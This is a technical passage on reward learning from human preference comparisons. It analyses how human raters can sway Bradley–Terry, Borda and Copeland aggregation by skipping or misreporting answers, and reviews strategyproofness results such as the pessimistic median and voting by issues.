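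Missing pairs do not always do this much damage. If the shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one set of scores reproduces all of them, and the number of comparisons behind each share makes no difference. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) found that Bradley–Terry rankings of algorithms held up substantially better than those of other methods as the proportion of missing comparisons grew. Comparisons go missing in that field because running every algorithm on every dataset is expensive, and that has little to do with which algorithm would have won. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates may become unstable if the network of comparisons is sparse or poorly connected. A strategic rater poses a different problem because she chooses which comparisons to skip based on how skipping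 them will affect the result.

### Four raters skip one question

The fifteen raters are a constructed example. The scores below come from solving the equations for their answers, not from training a model.

If everyone answers honestly, A beats B by 5 to 4, and A and B each beat C by 9 to 6. A has 14 wins in all and B has 13. Only differences between scores matter, so C's score can be fixed at 0. Writing *a* and *b* for the other two scores, the equations are

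$$9\,\sigma(a-b)+15\,\sigma(a)=14,\qquad 9\,\sigma(b-a)+15\,\sigma(b)=13$$

The solution is *a* = 0.468 and *b* = 0.344, so A leads.

Now suppose B's four supporters skip the question about A and C. They still report, truthfully, that B beats both. A loses four wins, and the number of comparisons between A and C falls from 15 to 11. The first equation becomes

$$9\,\sigma(a-b)+11\,\sigma(a)=10$$

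while the second stays the same. The solution is now *a* = 0.090 and *b* = 0.201, so B leads, although nobody has changed an answer about A and B.

If A's five supporters respond by skipping the question about B and C, C leads. The counts are then 5–4 for A against B, 5–6 for A against C, and 4–6 for B against C. The model fits all three counts exactly if the exponentials of the scores for A, B and C are in the ratio 5 : 4 : 6, matching the number of first choices each response has. With C's score set to 0, A's is ln(5/6) and B's is ln(4/6). This is the same standoff as in the Burr dilemma.

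| Reports | A–B | A–C | B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5–4 | 9–6 | 9–6 | **0.47** | 0.34 | 0 |
| B's four skip A against C | 5–4 | 5–6 | 9–6 | 0.09 | **0.20** | 0 |
| A's five also skip B against C | 5–4 | 5–6 | 4–6 | −0.18 | −0.41 | **0** |
| B's four report C over A, A's five are honest | 5–4 | 5–10 | 9–6 | −0.32 | **0.05** | 0 |

In the second row, the model predicts that a rater will prefer B to A about 53% of the time, although five of the nine raters who compared them chose A. The model lowers A's score to fit A's results against C, and A's win over B is too narrow to prevent that.

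Later training can magnify even gaps as small as these. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose β is 10 and the three responses start out equally likely. With honest reports, the model gives A 77% of the time, B 22% and C under 1%. When B's supporters skip their question, the shares become 23%, 68% and 9%. This makes B three times as likely as before, but it also makes C, the response they like least, more likely. When both camps skip, C appears 85% of the time.

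The omission works only if at least three of B's four supporters skip the question. If only two skip it, A stays ahead by 0.30 to 0.28. Lying takes fewer supporters, since one who reports C over A produces an exact tie between A and B, and two put B ahead. Making every question compulsory would therefore stop raters from changing the result without saying anything false, but it would not protect this reward model from raters who are willing to lie.

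Blanks do far less harm if they are unrelated to the answers. Suppose five of the fifteen comparisons between A and C are missing, three won by A and two by C. The count is then 6–4, the same proportion as before, and the scores are 0.49, 0.35 and 0. A developer who checks only how many answers are missing would judge this case slightly worse than the one in which B's supporters skip four.

### Blanks have less effect when everyone agrees

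Skipping a question removes a win for the rival, but it also removes a comparison. If raters have chosen A over C *w* times and C over A *l* times, *k* skipped answers change A's share of that pair from

$$\frac{w}{w+l}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{w-k}{w+l-k}$$

If *l* is 0, the share stays at 100% as long as anyone still answers. So leaving a comparison blank hurts a rival most when other people report the opposite view. B's supporters can succeed because C's six supporters report that C beats A.

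In the example of five people choosing a colour, blue's three supporters could stop reporting that they prefer red to green. The count for that pair would drop from 5–0 to 2–0, so red would still win every reported comparison with green. Solving the equations with green at 0 gives red 1.55 and blue 1.24 before the omission, and 0.95 and 0.90 after it, so red still leads, but by less. Under pessimistic Borda, where a missing win counts as a loss, the same omission would make blue win by 6 points to 4. To make blue win in the reward model, the three supporters could falsely report that they prefer green to red.

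The result therefore also depends on how the developer treats skipped questions. If the developer counts a blank as a tie, every pair has the same number of answers, so the Borda theorem applies and the fitted model ranks responses by averaged Borda. B's four supporters can then still make B win by skipping the comparison between A and C, as in the earlier example.

### Ballots that supply no pairs

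If the developer instead forms pairs only between responses that a rater has rated, C comes last, even though it has more first choices than either rival. C's six supporters rate only C, so they supply no pairs. The other nine raters, answering honestly, prefer A to B by 5 to 4, and prefer both to C by 9 to 0.

If B's four supporters now cast bullet ballots, rating only B, this conversion also drops them from the data, as if they had not taken part. The five A supporters then supply all the comparisons, and A stays first. They agree on every pair, so no finite scores minimize the plain loss. Adding half the sum of the squared scores as a penalty gives scores of 1.35 for A, 0 for B and −1.35 for C.

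Leaving only A unrated is no better for B's supporters. It removes their reports of A over C, but also their reports of B over A, which lower A's score most directly. Suppose C's supporters had rated all three responses, with A and B tied at the bottom. If B's supporters then rated B and C but not A, B would fall to last place, with scores of 0.49 for A, 0 for C and −0.08 for B.

Raters can get around this protection by giving a false rating instead of leaving a blank. If a B supporter gives B a 5, C a 0 and A a false 0, her ballot ranks B over A and B over C, with a tie between A and C. Suppose again that C's supporters rate all three. If the developer drops ties, four such ballots produce the second row of the table, and B wins. If the developer counts a tie as half a win for each side, A has 15 wins to B's 16 from the same number of comparisons, and B still wins.

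A developer can also cause the omission even if raters leave nothing out. UltraFeedback's pairing method matches the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one, so it would never use a B supporter's view that A beats C. If all fifteen raters honestly rated everything and the developer converted each ballot this way, the expected counts would be 2.5–2, 2.5–3 and 2–3. These have the same proportions as the third row of the table, so C would come first, as it does when both camps withhold their second choices.

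### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers collect several answers to each question and train on the majority answer as a single label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, treating the size of the majority as noise. Every share $p_{ij}$ then becomes 1 or 0, and the sum in the Borda theorem becomes the number of opponents that a response beats head to head. The same proof shows that the scores rank responses by that number, which is Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues state this result as a lemma.

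Xiao and colleagues argue that standard training often works this way even without a vote. Assigning two labelers to each comparison would roughly double the cost of annotation, so they assume that exactly one labeler answers each question. Each share is again 1 or 0, and they prove that a response that beats every other in the labels gets the highest score. This guarantee applies to the labels rather than to the opinions of the raters as a group. With one labeler per question, a single person can reverse the "majority" by lying or remove the pair by skipping it.

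With honest answers, the fifteen raters' majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, so A wins. If B's four supporters skip the question about A and C, C beats A by 6 to 5. The labels then form a cycle in which each response has one win, so all three get the same score. The skipped answers stop A from winning outright but don't put B ahead, although they would if individual answers were used instead of majority labels. Majority labels also change in jumps, since two skipped answers change nothing, three leave A and C tied, and four reverse the label.

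If A's supporters also skip their question, C beats A by 6 to 5 and B by 6 to 4. C is now the Condorcet winner of the reported ballots, although nine of the fifteen raters like it least. Any method that guarantees victory to a Condorcet winner must put C first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes such a method, which adds a separate correction to each response's score, and proves that the scores respect unanimous preferences, majority favourites and Condorcet winners whenever the required corrections exist. These guarantees are based on the reported ballots, so they can force the method to preserve a distortion caused by strategic blanks.

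An and colleagues propose a loss that imitates Copeland's rule without taking a vote first. It gives a bounded reward for putting a pair in the right order, so that a decisive lead earns little more than a modest one, and penalises large gaps to keep the scores finite. They prove that the best gap for a single pair always favours the majority's choice. This implies that for A and C taken alone, the four blanks would reverse the preferred order. The proof does not show how the loss would resolve a cycle, where no set of scores can satisfy every majority.

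*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) suggests another variant of Copeland's rule that also respects unanimity. The rule doesn't need complete rankings, only which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair. The paper notes that a developer could estimate these from a sample. This makes the rule practical for incomplete data, but only if the raters who answer a question are representative of those who skip it. Nine of the fifteen raters prefer A to C, but most of those who answer prefer C.

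### Every pairwise rule can be manipulated

Changing how the pairs are counted cannot remove every incentive to misreport. In *On the Computational Hardness of Manipulating Pairwise Voting Rules*, Vaish, Misra and colleagues (2016) study rules that choose one winner from any collection of pairwise answers. Voters may skip questions and may even hold preferences that run in a circle. They prove that with at least three candidates and two voters, any such rule under which every candidate can win can be manipulated.

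The proof assumes that a rule is safe and derives a contradiction. Let every voter hold the same circular preferences, and call the winner *x*. Some candidate *y* beats *x* on every ballot. Change the ballots one at a time so that *y* beats everyone and *x* beats everyone except *y*. *x* must still win after each change. If *y* won, the voter who changed her ballot would have gained, since *y* beats *x* on her old ballot. If some third candidate won, a voter who truly held the new preferences would gain by going back to the old ballot. So *x* wins even when every ballot puts *y* first.

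But *y* can win under some set of ballots. If voters change those ballots one at a time to rank *y* first, *y* must keep winning; otherwise, a voter with the new preferences would do better by submitting her old ballot. If they then switch one at a time to the ballots under which *x* won, *y* must lose at some point. The voter whose switch makes *y* lose prefers *y* to every other option, so she would gain by not switching. The rule is therefore manipulable after all.

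Unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result also applies to a rule that always follows one voter. If that voter's preferences run in a circle, she has no favourite, so she prefers something else to whatever the rule picks. This reliance on circular preferences also limits what the result adds for raters with consistent opinions, whom Gibbard's theorem already covers. Neither theorem shows that a rater would benefit from leaving a comparison blank rather than misreporting in some other way.

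Pairwise Borda, one of the rules that Vaish and colleagues examine, scores each candidate by adding up the share of answers it wins against each opponent. In their example, three voters' answers give A 7/6 points, B 3/2 and C 1/3, so B wins. A fourth voter, whose favourite is A, then reports that A beats both rivals. The scores become 17/12, 4/3 and 1/4, and A wins. If the interface lets her compare only A with C, she cannot change the result. A developer can therefore limit a rater's influence to some extent by choosing which questions she can answer.

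With honest answers from the fifteen raters, pairwise Borda gives A 1.16, B 1.04 and C 0.80. If B's four supporters skip the question about A and C, B wins with 1.04 to A's 1.01 and C's 0.95. All four must skip it to change the winner, whereas three are enough in the Bradley–Terry fit. If A's supporters also skip the question about B and C, C wins with 1.15.

Vaish and colleagues also study how hard it is for one voter who knows everyone else's answers to work out whether she can get a chosen candidate elected. The table covers the case in which she may compare every pair. "Hard" means NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

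| Rule | Must answer everything, without contradictions | Must answer everything, contradictions allowed | May skip questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Borda | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Copeland, a tie worth 0 or 1 | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Copeland, a tie worth ½ | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Copeland, a tie worth any other fraction | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Under pairwise Borda, allowing skips turns finding the best ballot from an easy problem into a hard one, because the voter has more possible ballots to search. As with ranked ballots, this is weak protection when there are few responses. With three possible answers to each question, five responses allow only 59,049 ballots. Nine responses allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, but a rater doesn't need to find the best ballot if an obvious one works, such as skipping any question that would help her favourite's main rival. Her greater difficulty is that she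 seldom knows how others have answered, though the researchers assume she does.

### Reward models fitted to ratings

A developer can also train a reward model to predict ratings directly. If the model minimises squared error and can give each response any score, the best score for a response is the average of the ratings it received. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with enough data such a model recovers the average value people place on each response, provided they report those values.

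B's supporters would then raise A's score by leaving A unrated, as in the earlier example of averages. So the people who can help B by skipping a comparison of A with C would hurt B by skipping their rating of A. A rater who doesn't know how a developer will use her feedback can't tell whether skipping a comparison or skipping a rating would help her.

Ratings can also show how strongly people prefer an answer, while comparisons record only which answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the few who need it. With comparisons, the majority's mild preference wins. Averaged ratings could reflect the minority's greater need.

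Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the order of these averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers. A developer who wants the averages must therefore collect some other kind of feedback. But a rule that responds to strong feelings also responds to people who exaggerate them, and the researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

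### What shared features add

The calculations so far let each response's score vary independently. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every response to every prompt, so a rater's answer about one response can change the scores of others, including some that no rater has seen.

Suppose the model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as length and politeness, and that responses D and E to a different prompt differ in exactly the same way as A and C. D's lead over E must then equal A's lead over C. With honest answers from the fifteen raters and no other relevant data, that lead is 0.47. It falls to 0.09 when B's supporters skip their question, and to −0.18 when A's supporters skip theirs as well. E would then outrank D on a prompt that none of these raters had judged. But if thousands of other comparisons bear on the same features, four blanks have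 little effect, and a group would have to skip similar questions across many prompts to have much influence.

Shared features can produce errors even when raters answer every comparison. Because the model cannot represent every possible ranking, fitting some comparisons may mean getting others wrong, including ones on which all raters agree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proved this for reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their parameters.

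Hollender and Kraiczy's simplest illustration uses one rater, two features and a limit on the overall size of the weights. Response *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0), and *c* has (−δ, δ), where δ is tiny. The rater cares mostly about the second feature and slightly about the first, so she prefers *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*. Because *b* and *c* have almost identical features, any allowed weights give them nearly equal scores, and the loss depends mainly on the two comparisons with *a*. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which ranks *b* above *c* even though the only rater prefers *c*. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Comparisons between very different responses, or along common kinds of difference, have more influence on how it is divided among the features. With several raters, disagreement can have a similar effect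 even if the developer sets no limit.

In such a model, skipping a comparison between near-identical answers has almost no effect, but skipping one between very different answers may shift the weights that the model applies to every answer.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that changing the data can make weighted sums respect unanimity again. Under suitable assumptions, the comparisons need only cover all kinds of difference evenly and have the same distance between the two responses in every pair. The result can still go against majority preferences. Developers therefore have a reason to choose comparisons carefully, but they don't control which ones raters answer. If raters skip comparisons that would help a rival, the remaining answers may lack the even spread that the proof requires.

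## Strategyproofness results for reward learning

Two groups of researchers have studied whether a developer can combine raters' preferences so that raters gain nothing by lying. Both found rules that give some protection against lying, but the conditions those rules depend on may not hold when raters can skip.

### Raters who report false weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each response by *d* numerical features, such as length or politeness. Each of *k* raters has a private weight for every feature, and her reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. She answers *n* comparisons, with randomness that follows the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then chooses a policy, which is a rule for which response to give to each prompt. Each rater wants the policy to give her a high expected reward, and social welfare is the average of these expected rewards over raters.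 A strategic rater answers every comparison as though she had different weights.

Their simplest example has two raters, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two possible responses:

| Response | Features | Reward for rater 1 | Reward for rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *b* | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method, estimates each rater's weights and picks the policy with the highest total reward, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With plenty of honest data, it picks *a*. If rater 1 answers as though her weights were (1, −1), her apparent reward for *a* drops to 0. The apparent totals are then 1/2 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so the method picks *b*. Rater 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

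Rater 1 has no view about the second feature but pretends to dislike it, which is closest to what Kruger and Terzopoulou call addition. She doesn't have to reverse her preference between *a* and *b*. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she would choose *b* about 56% of the time if she answered honestly, and she chooses it about 68% of the time with the false weights.

A rater can exploit MaxMin-RLHF in the same way. This method picks the policy under which the worst-off rater does best. Suppose rater 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Response *a* gives both raters 1/2, while *b* gives 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2, so the method picks *a*. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), *a* appears to give her 0, and the method switches to *b*.

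One rater who lies can also eliminate almost all the welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this using a feature that no rater values. In a version with eleven raters, ten put a weight of 1 on the first feature and one puts a weight of 1 on the second. Response *a* has features (0.990, 0, 0) and *b* has (0, 0.1, 0.995). Honest reports lead to *a*, with a total reward of 9.9, none of which goes to the eleventh rater. If she claims a weight of 10 on the third feature and none on the others, *b* appears to be worth 9.95 and *a* still appears to be worth 9.9. The developer therefore deploys *b*, whose true total is 0.1. The example depends on letting her claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. Scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would stop this lie from working, but wouldn't stop every lie.

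### Why strategyproofness can cost a factor of *k*

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method achieves only about 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They prove this by turning the method into a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

If each response has its own feature, a rater can value the responses in any order. Suppose each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule that elects whichever response the method picks. By the theorem, this rule either follows one fixed rater or can elect at most two responses. If it can elect at most two, the raters may all favour two other responses, and the method then gets almost no welfare. If it follows one rater, she may rank response 1 first and response 2 second, while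 everyone else ranks response 2 first and response 1 last. The method then picks response 1, worth about 1 in total, although response 2 is worth nearly *k*, so with fifteen raters it gets about a fifteenth of the possible welfare.

Using chance doesn't help, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of rules that follow one voter and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose *k* raters each have a different favourite but share the same close second choice. Following any one rater produces a response worth about 1, while the shared second choice is worth nearly *k*. If many responses could be that shared choice, the rules restricted to two options will rarely pick it.

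These cases are extreme because they require almost everyone to be nearly indifferent between a divisive response and one that suits everybody. The theorem therefore rules out a good guarantee that holds for all possible opinions, but it doesn't predict the loss for a typical group of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses this trade-off alongside payment schemes, which reward truthful answers directly.

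### The pessimistic median

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make a rater's answers most probable.)

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that probably contains the weights behind her answers.
3. Take one point from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature. Do this for every possible choice of points.
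4. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any of these medians gives it, and pick the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee requires the average feature values that policies can produce to form a box, meaning that a developer can raise or lower any one feature to its limit whatever the values of the others. The best policy then depends only on the signs of the feature weights, maximising each feature with a positive weight and minimising each feature with a negative one.

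Each feature thus becomes a vote between two directions, and Moulin's median result applies to each vote. A rater who likes politeness cannot turn a negative median weight on politeness positive by misreporting. With an even number of raters, the method has to use one of the two middle weights, because averaging them would let a rater change the sign by exaggerating.

The box is also why the method can avoid the factor of *k*. In the proof of that result, producing one response more often means producing the others less often, so the developer can't set each feature independently.

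Without the box, the median can be manipulated. Suppose the responses are again *a* = (1/2, 1/2) and *b* = (3/4, 0), and three raters have weights (4, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 0). The median weights are (1, 1), which favour *a* by 1 to 3/4. If the first rater reports (4, 0), the median becomes (1, 0), which favours *b* by 3/4 to 1/2, and her true reward rises from 2.5 to 3. Real features are often linked in this way. For example, a developer can hardly make answers both as thorough and as short as possible.

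#### The two bounds

Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer sees noisy answers rather than weights. A rater who mildly likes politeness may, by bad luck, give answers that suggest she dislikes it. Answering as though she liked it strongly makes this error less likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, her gain from any misreport is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

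where *c* is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the features that policies can produce. If all her comparisons involve equally polite responses, they reveal nothing about her view of politeness, and $\kappa_i$ is large. Four times as many comparisons of the same kind halve the bound.

The second bound limits how far welfare falls below the optimum when raters are honest:

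$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^{*}.$$

Here $\kappa_i^{*}$ measures how poorly rater *i*'s comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, because exaggeration only makes noise less likely to flip the sign of a weight.

The first term falls as raters are added, but the second grows in proportion to *k*. With ten times as many raters, a developer would need about a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term roughly steady. The factor of *k* remains even if all the raters have identical preferences. This makes the guarantee difficult to obtain for projects that collect a few answers from each of many people.

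The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average as raters are added. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if they are skewed. Suppose nine of every ten raters give a feature a weight of −1 and the tenth gives it 10. The average is 0.1 and the median is −1, however many raters take part. Preferences in Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical college-aid chatbot example follow this pattern, so the median would reflect the majority's mild preference.

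### What a skip option changes

Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that a rater cannot influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the comparisons she sees and not on her answers. Their model has no skip option, so we can only infer what skipping would do. A rater who can skip decides which comparisons enter her data, which gives her some control over both $\kappa_i$ and $n$.

Suppose there are two features, length and politeness, which policies can set anywhere from −1 to 1. A rater sees 100 comparisons. In 50 the responses differ by one unit of length alone, and in the other 50 by one unit of politeness alone. In this case

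$$\frac{\kappa_i}{\sqrt n}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{length}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{politeness}}}},$$

where the two counts are the comparisons she answers. If she answers all of them, the result is 0.2. If she skips 45 of the comparisons about politeness, it rises to 0.47, and the bound computed from her data more than doubles. If she skips all 50, there is no finite bound.

In this idealised case, she has no reason to skip a whole feature, even though the bound is looser. If she answers nothing about politeness, the method has to allow for any weight she might have. When the other raters are evenly split, the median could then be positive or negative, and the cautious choice is neutral politeness, whereas honest answers would have settled the matter in her favour. When the others are not evenly split, her weight makes no difference.

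A rater's skipped ratings can still leave other people worse off. The welfare bound depends on the largest $\kappa_i^{*}$ of any rater, so one person who never rates politeness can remove the guarantee for everyone, even if she just ran out of time.

A rater can also misrepresent her preferences by skipping comparisons. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of the same kind, she would choose the more polite response 60 times and the ruder one 40 times. If she skips those 40, she appears to prefer the more polite response every time. If she instead submits all 40 but only 10 of the 60, she appears to prefer the ruder response by four to one. A developer checking for false answers would find none, because every answer she submits is honest.

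### A separate vote on every query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy answers. They ask how to combine weights that raters report directly. In their model, users send the finished system queries, each of which offers two options. Rater *n*'s welfare, compared with tossing a coin each time, is

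$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_z\left[m_{n,z}\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

Here $m_{n,z}$ is her reward for the first option in query *z* minus her reward for the second, and $p_z$ is the chance that the system picks the first.

Under a rule called voting by issues, each rater's weights determine which option she prefers on every query, and that option gets one vote regardless of how strongly she prefers it. A separate rule for each query turns the votes into $p_z$. If everyone votes for the same option, this rule must pick it, and an extra vote for an option must never lower that option's chances. Simple majority meets both conditions, as does picking each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

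Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. A rater's vote on a query affects only that query's term in her welfare, and an honest vote makes that term as large as she can make it. Since honest weights produce an honest vote on every query, no other report gives her higher welfare.

Four of the fifteen raters support B, and they can make B the top response in a Bradley–Terry model by claiming to prefer C to A. If majority vote settles each query separately, the same lie changes the result between A and C from 9–6 for A to 10–5 for C. The system then picks C over A, an outcome B's supporters dislike, and still picks A over B by 5 votes to 4.

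The result has several conditions:

- Raters' rewards must be weighted sums of a fixed set of features. If training also changes the features, the guarantee holds only approximately.
- Welfare must add up across queries. A rater who cares whether the system's answers are consistent with one another is not covered.
- No rater may be indifferent between the two options in a query. This condition is mild, because breaking her ties arbitrarily doesn't affect her welfare. C's supporters, for example, don't care how the system chooses between A and B.
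- The designer must fix the raters' voting weights before seeing any reports.
- The designer must know, at least approximately, which queries users will send.

#### Random dictatorship

A random dictatorship draws one rater, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the system that person's ideal behaviour. On average, this is the same as picking each option in proportion to its weighted share of the vote, so it is a form of voting by issues. Drawing a new rater for every query gives the same average. For the query about A and C, honest votes give A a 60% chance, and the false votes from B's supporters would cut it to 33%.

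Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer can replace the lottery with a single fixed-weight model that gives every rater the same average welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired. The model may answer a given query with different probabilities than the lottery would.

A random dictatorship ignores the strength of preferences, so its loss of welfare has no general limit. Suppose again that nine raters prefer the second option by 1 and the tenth prefers the first by 10. The first option is better in total, and always picking it would add 0.5 to total welfare compared with tossing a coin. A random dictatorship with equal weights picks it only a tenth of the time, so expected total welfare is 0.4 lower than with a coin toss.

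Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, weighting every participant equally. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the share of people who favour the more popular option and the share who favour the other.

| Choices about | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
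| Where to send donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. On the language-model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, the rule kept 74% of the possible welfare, far more than the worst-case theorem would suggest for so many raters. These figures compare the rule with the best policy for the preferences fitted to people's actual choices. They measure the welfare lost under the rule but not how much manipulation it would prevent, because the participants weren't responding to this rule.

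### Whether skipping a query can pay

Voting by issues, as Wojtowicz and colleagues define it, requires every rater to vote on every query, so a designer who allows blanks has to decide how to count them. The same paper gives a general test for strategyproofness, based on the menu of results that one rater can bring about once the others have reported. A rule is strategyproof exactly when this menu doesn't depend on her own report and her honest report always selects the result she likes best from it. If she can leave blanks, the menu also includes the results that blanks produce.

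Several natural conventions pass this test. If a blank counts as half a vote for each option, voting honestly is always at least as good for her as leaving a blank. The same is true if the rule drops blanks and uses the share of the votes cast, because a vote for an option can never lower its share. If 6 of 10 other voters choose her preferred option, her vote raises its share from 60% to 64%. An honest rating, by contrast, can lower a response's average.

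Two other conventions fail to prevent strategic omission. The first is a quorum. Suppose a query needs ten votes, and the system gives its default answer if there are fewer. Nine people have voted, six of them against the default. A rater who prefers the default should stay silent, because her vote would complete the quorum and the default would lose.

The second is a weight that depends on how many queries a rater answers. Suppose each rater has a total weight of 1, divided equally among the queries she votes on. A rater who answers only one query out of ten has ten times the influence on it that she would have if she answered them all, so she has an incentive to skip those she cares less about. An interface that replaces each skipped question with a new one has a similar effect if it asks everyone for the same number of answers, because she can use her answers on the topics that matter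 to her. Both cases break the condition that the designer fixes the weights in advance.

When designers of automated auctions can't prove that a mechanism is strategyproof, they use a related test. They train a neural network to run the auction and penalise it for regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*). The search for the best misreport can miss it, so a mechanism may look safe in training but fail against a better search. Applying this approach to reward models would require including blanks among the misreports in the search.

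### When one reward ties the queries together

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF can come close to voting by issues, even though a Bradley–Terry model doesn't settle each comparison separately. Their result requires that raters always choose the response they prefer, that training and deployment contain the same mix of queries, and that the deployed system picks between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. Under these conditions, the trained system gives every rater the same average welfare as a system that answers each query by copying a randomly chosen rater.

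If raters' answers vary, this protection disappears. A rater with a mild preference should answer as though it were stronger, and under the model's assumptions, more exaggeration is always better. Skipping can pay as well. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a formula for how welfare changes when training gives slightly more weight to one rater's answers on one query. Applied to her own welfare, and with the same mix of queries in training and deployment, it reduces to

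$$(q_{n,z}-p_z)\,m_{n,z},$$

where $q_{n,z}$ is how often she picks the first option and $p_z$ is how often the system does. Suppose she mildly prefers the first option and picks it 60% of the time, while the system already picks it 80% of the time. The formula is negative, so her honest answers pull the system away from the option she likes, and she does better by skipping some of them. If she always picked her preferred option, the formula would be positive, and skipping a few answers would hurt her.

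The fifteen raters never vary their answers, yet B's supporters can make B the top response by skipping or lying. This is possible because getting the top score differs from getting a good result over many pairwise queries. Suppose the deployed system answers 39 queries in the same proportions as the honest data: 9 between A and B, 15 between A and C, and 15 between B and C. The table shows how often it would pick each response, using the fitted scores from the earlier example.

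| Reports | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 14 | 13 | 12 | A |
| B's four skip A against C | 12.1 | 13 | 13.9 | B |
| B's four report C over A | 10 | 13 | 16 | B |

B's total stays at 13 in every row. After the lie or the omission, the system picks B over A more often, but it picks B over C less often by the same number of queries. Both tactics backfire in this kind of deployment because their only net effect is to replace A with C in some answers, which B's supporters don't want.

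Developers usually optimise the language model against the fitted scores rather than choosing responses with the fitted model's own probabilities, so the equivalence between RLHF and voting by issues no longer applies. In the earlier calculation with strong optimisation, B's supporters gain by skipping the question about A and C, because the omission makes B the most common response.

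## Limiting one rater's influence when few people rate each response

Deciding each query by a separate vote protects honest voters, but if only one person votes on a query, that person decides the result. Reward-learning data can have only one vote per query, as in the RLHF model in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), where one annotator is picked at random to answer each query.

If only one person rates a response, that rating is both its average and its median. With two raters, each can still change the result a lot. Suppose the first gives a 5 and the second, who thinks the response deserves a 4, gives it 0 to help a rival response. The average is then 2.5 instead of 4.5, and the lower of the two middle grades, which majority judgment uses, is 0 instead of 4.

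Adding raters reduces each one's influence on an average, but not always on a median. If 500 people give a response 0 and 500 give it 5, one more rater can decide whether the median is 0 or 5. Statisticians often measure robustness by the breakdown point, the share of the inputs that someone must control to move the result arbitrarily far. It is 1/*n* for an average of *n* ratings and about half for a median. In *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026) object that this measure ignores manipulation that moves the result by a limited amount, and that it never rules out strategic voting.

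### A cap on each ballot

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose limiting what any one ballot can do. Let $V_a(\theta)$ be the score that a rule gives response *a* when the ballots are θ, and let $\theta_{-i}$ be the same ballots without rater *i*'s. The rule is *L*-Lipschitz resilient if

$$|V_a(\theta)-V_a(\theta_{-i})|\le L$$

for every response, every rater and every possible set of ballots. It follows that the ballots of *F* raters together can move a score by at most *F* times *L* from where it would be without them.

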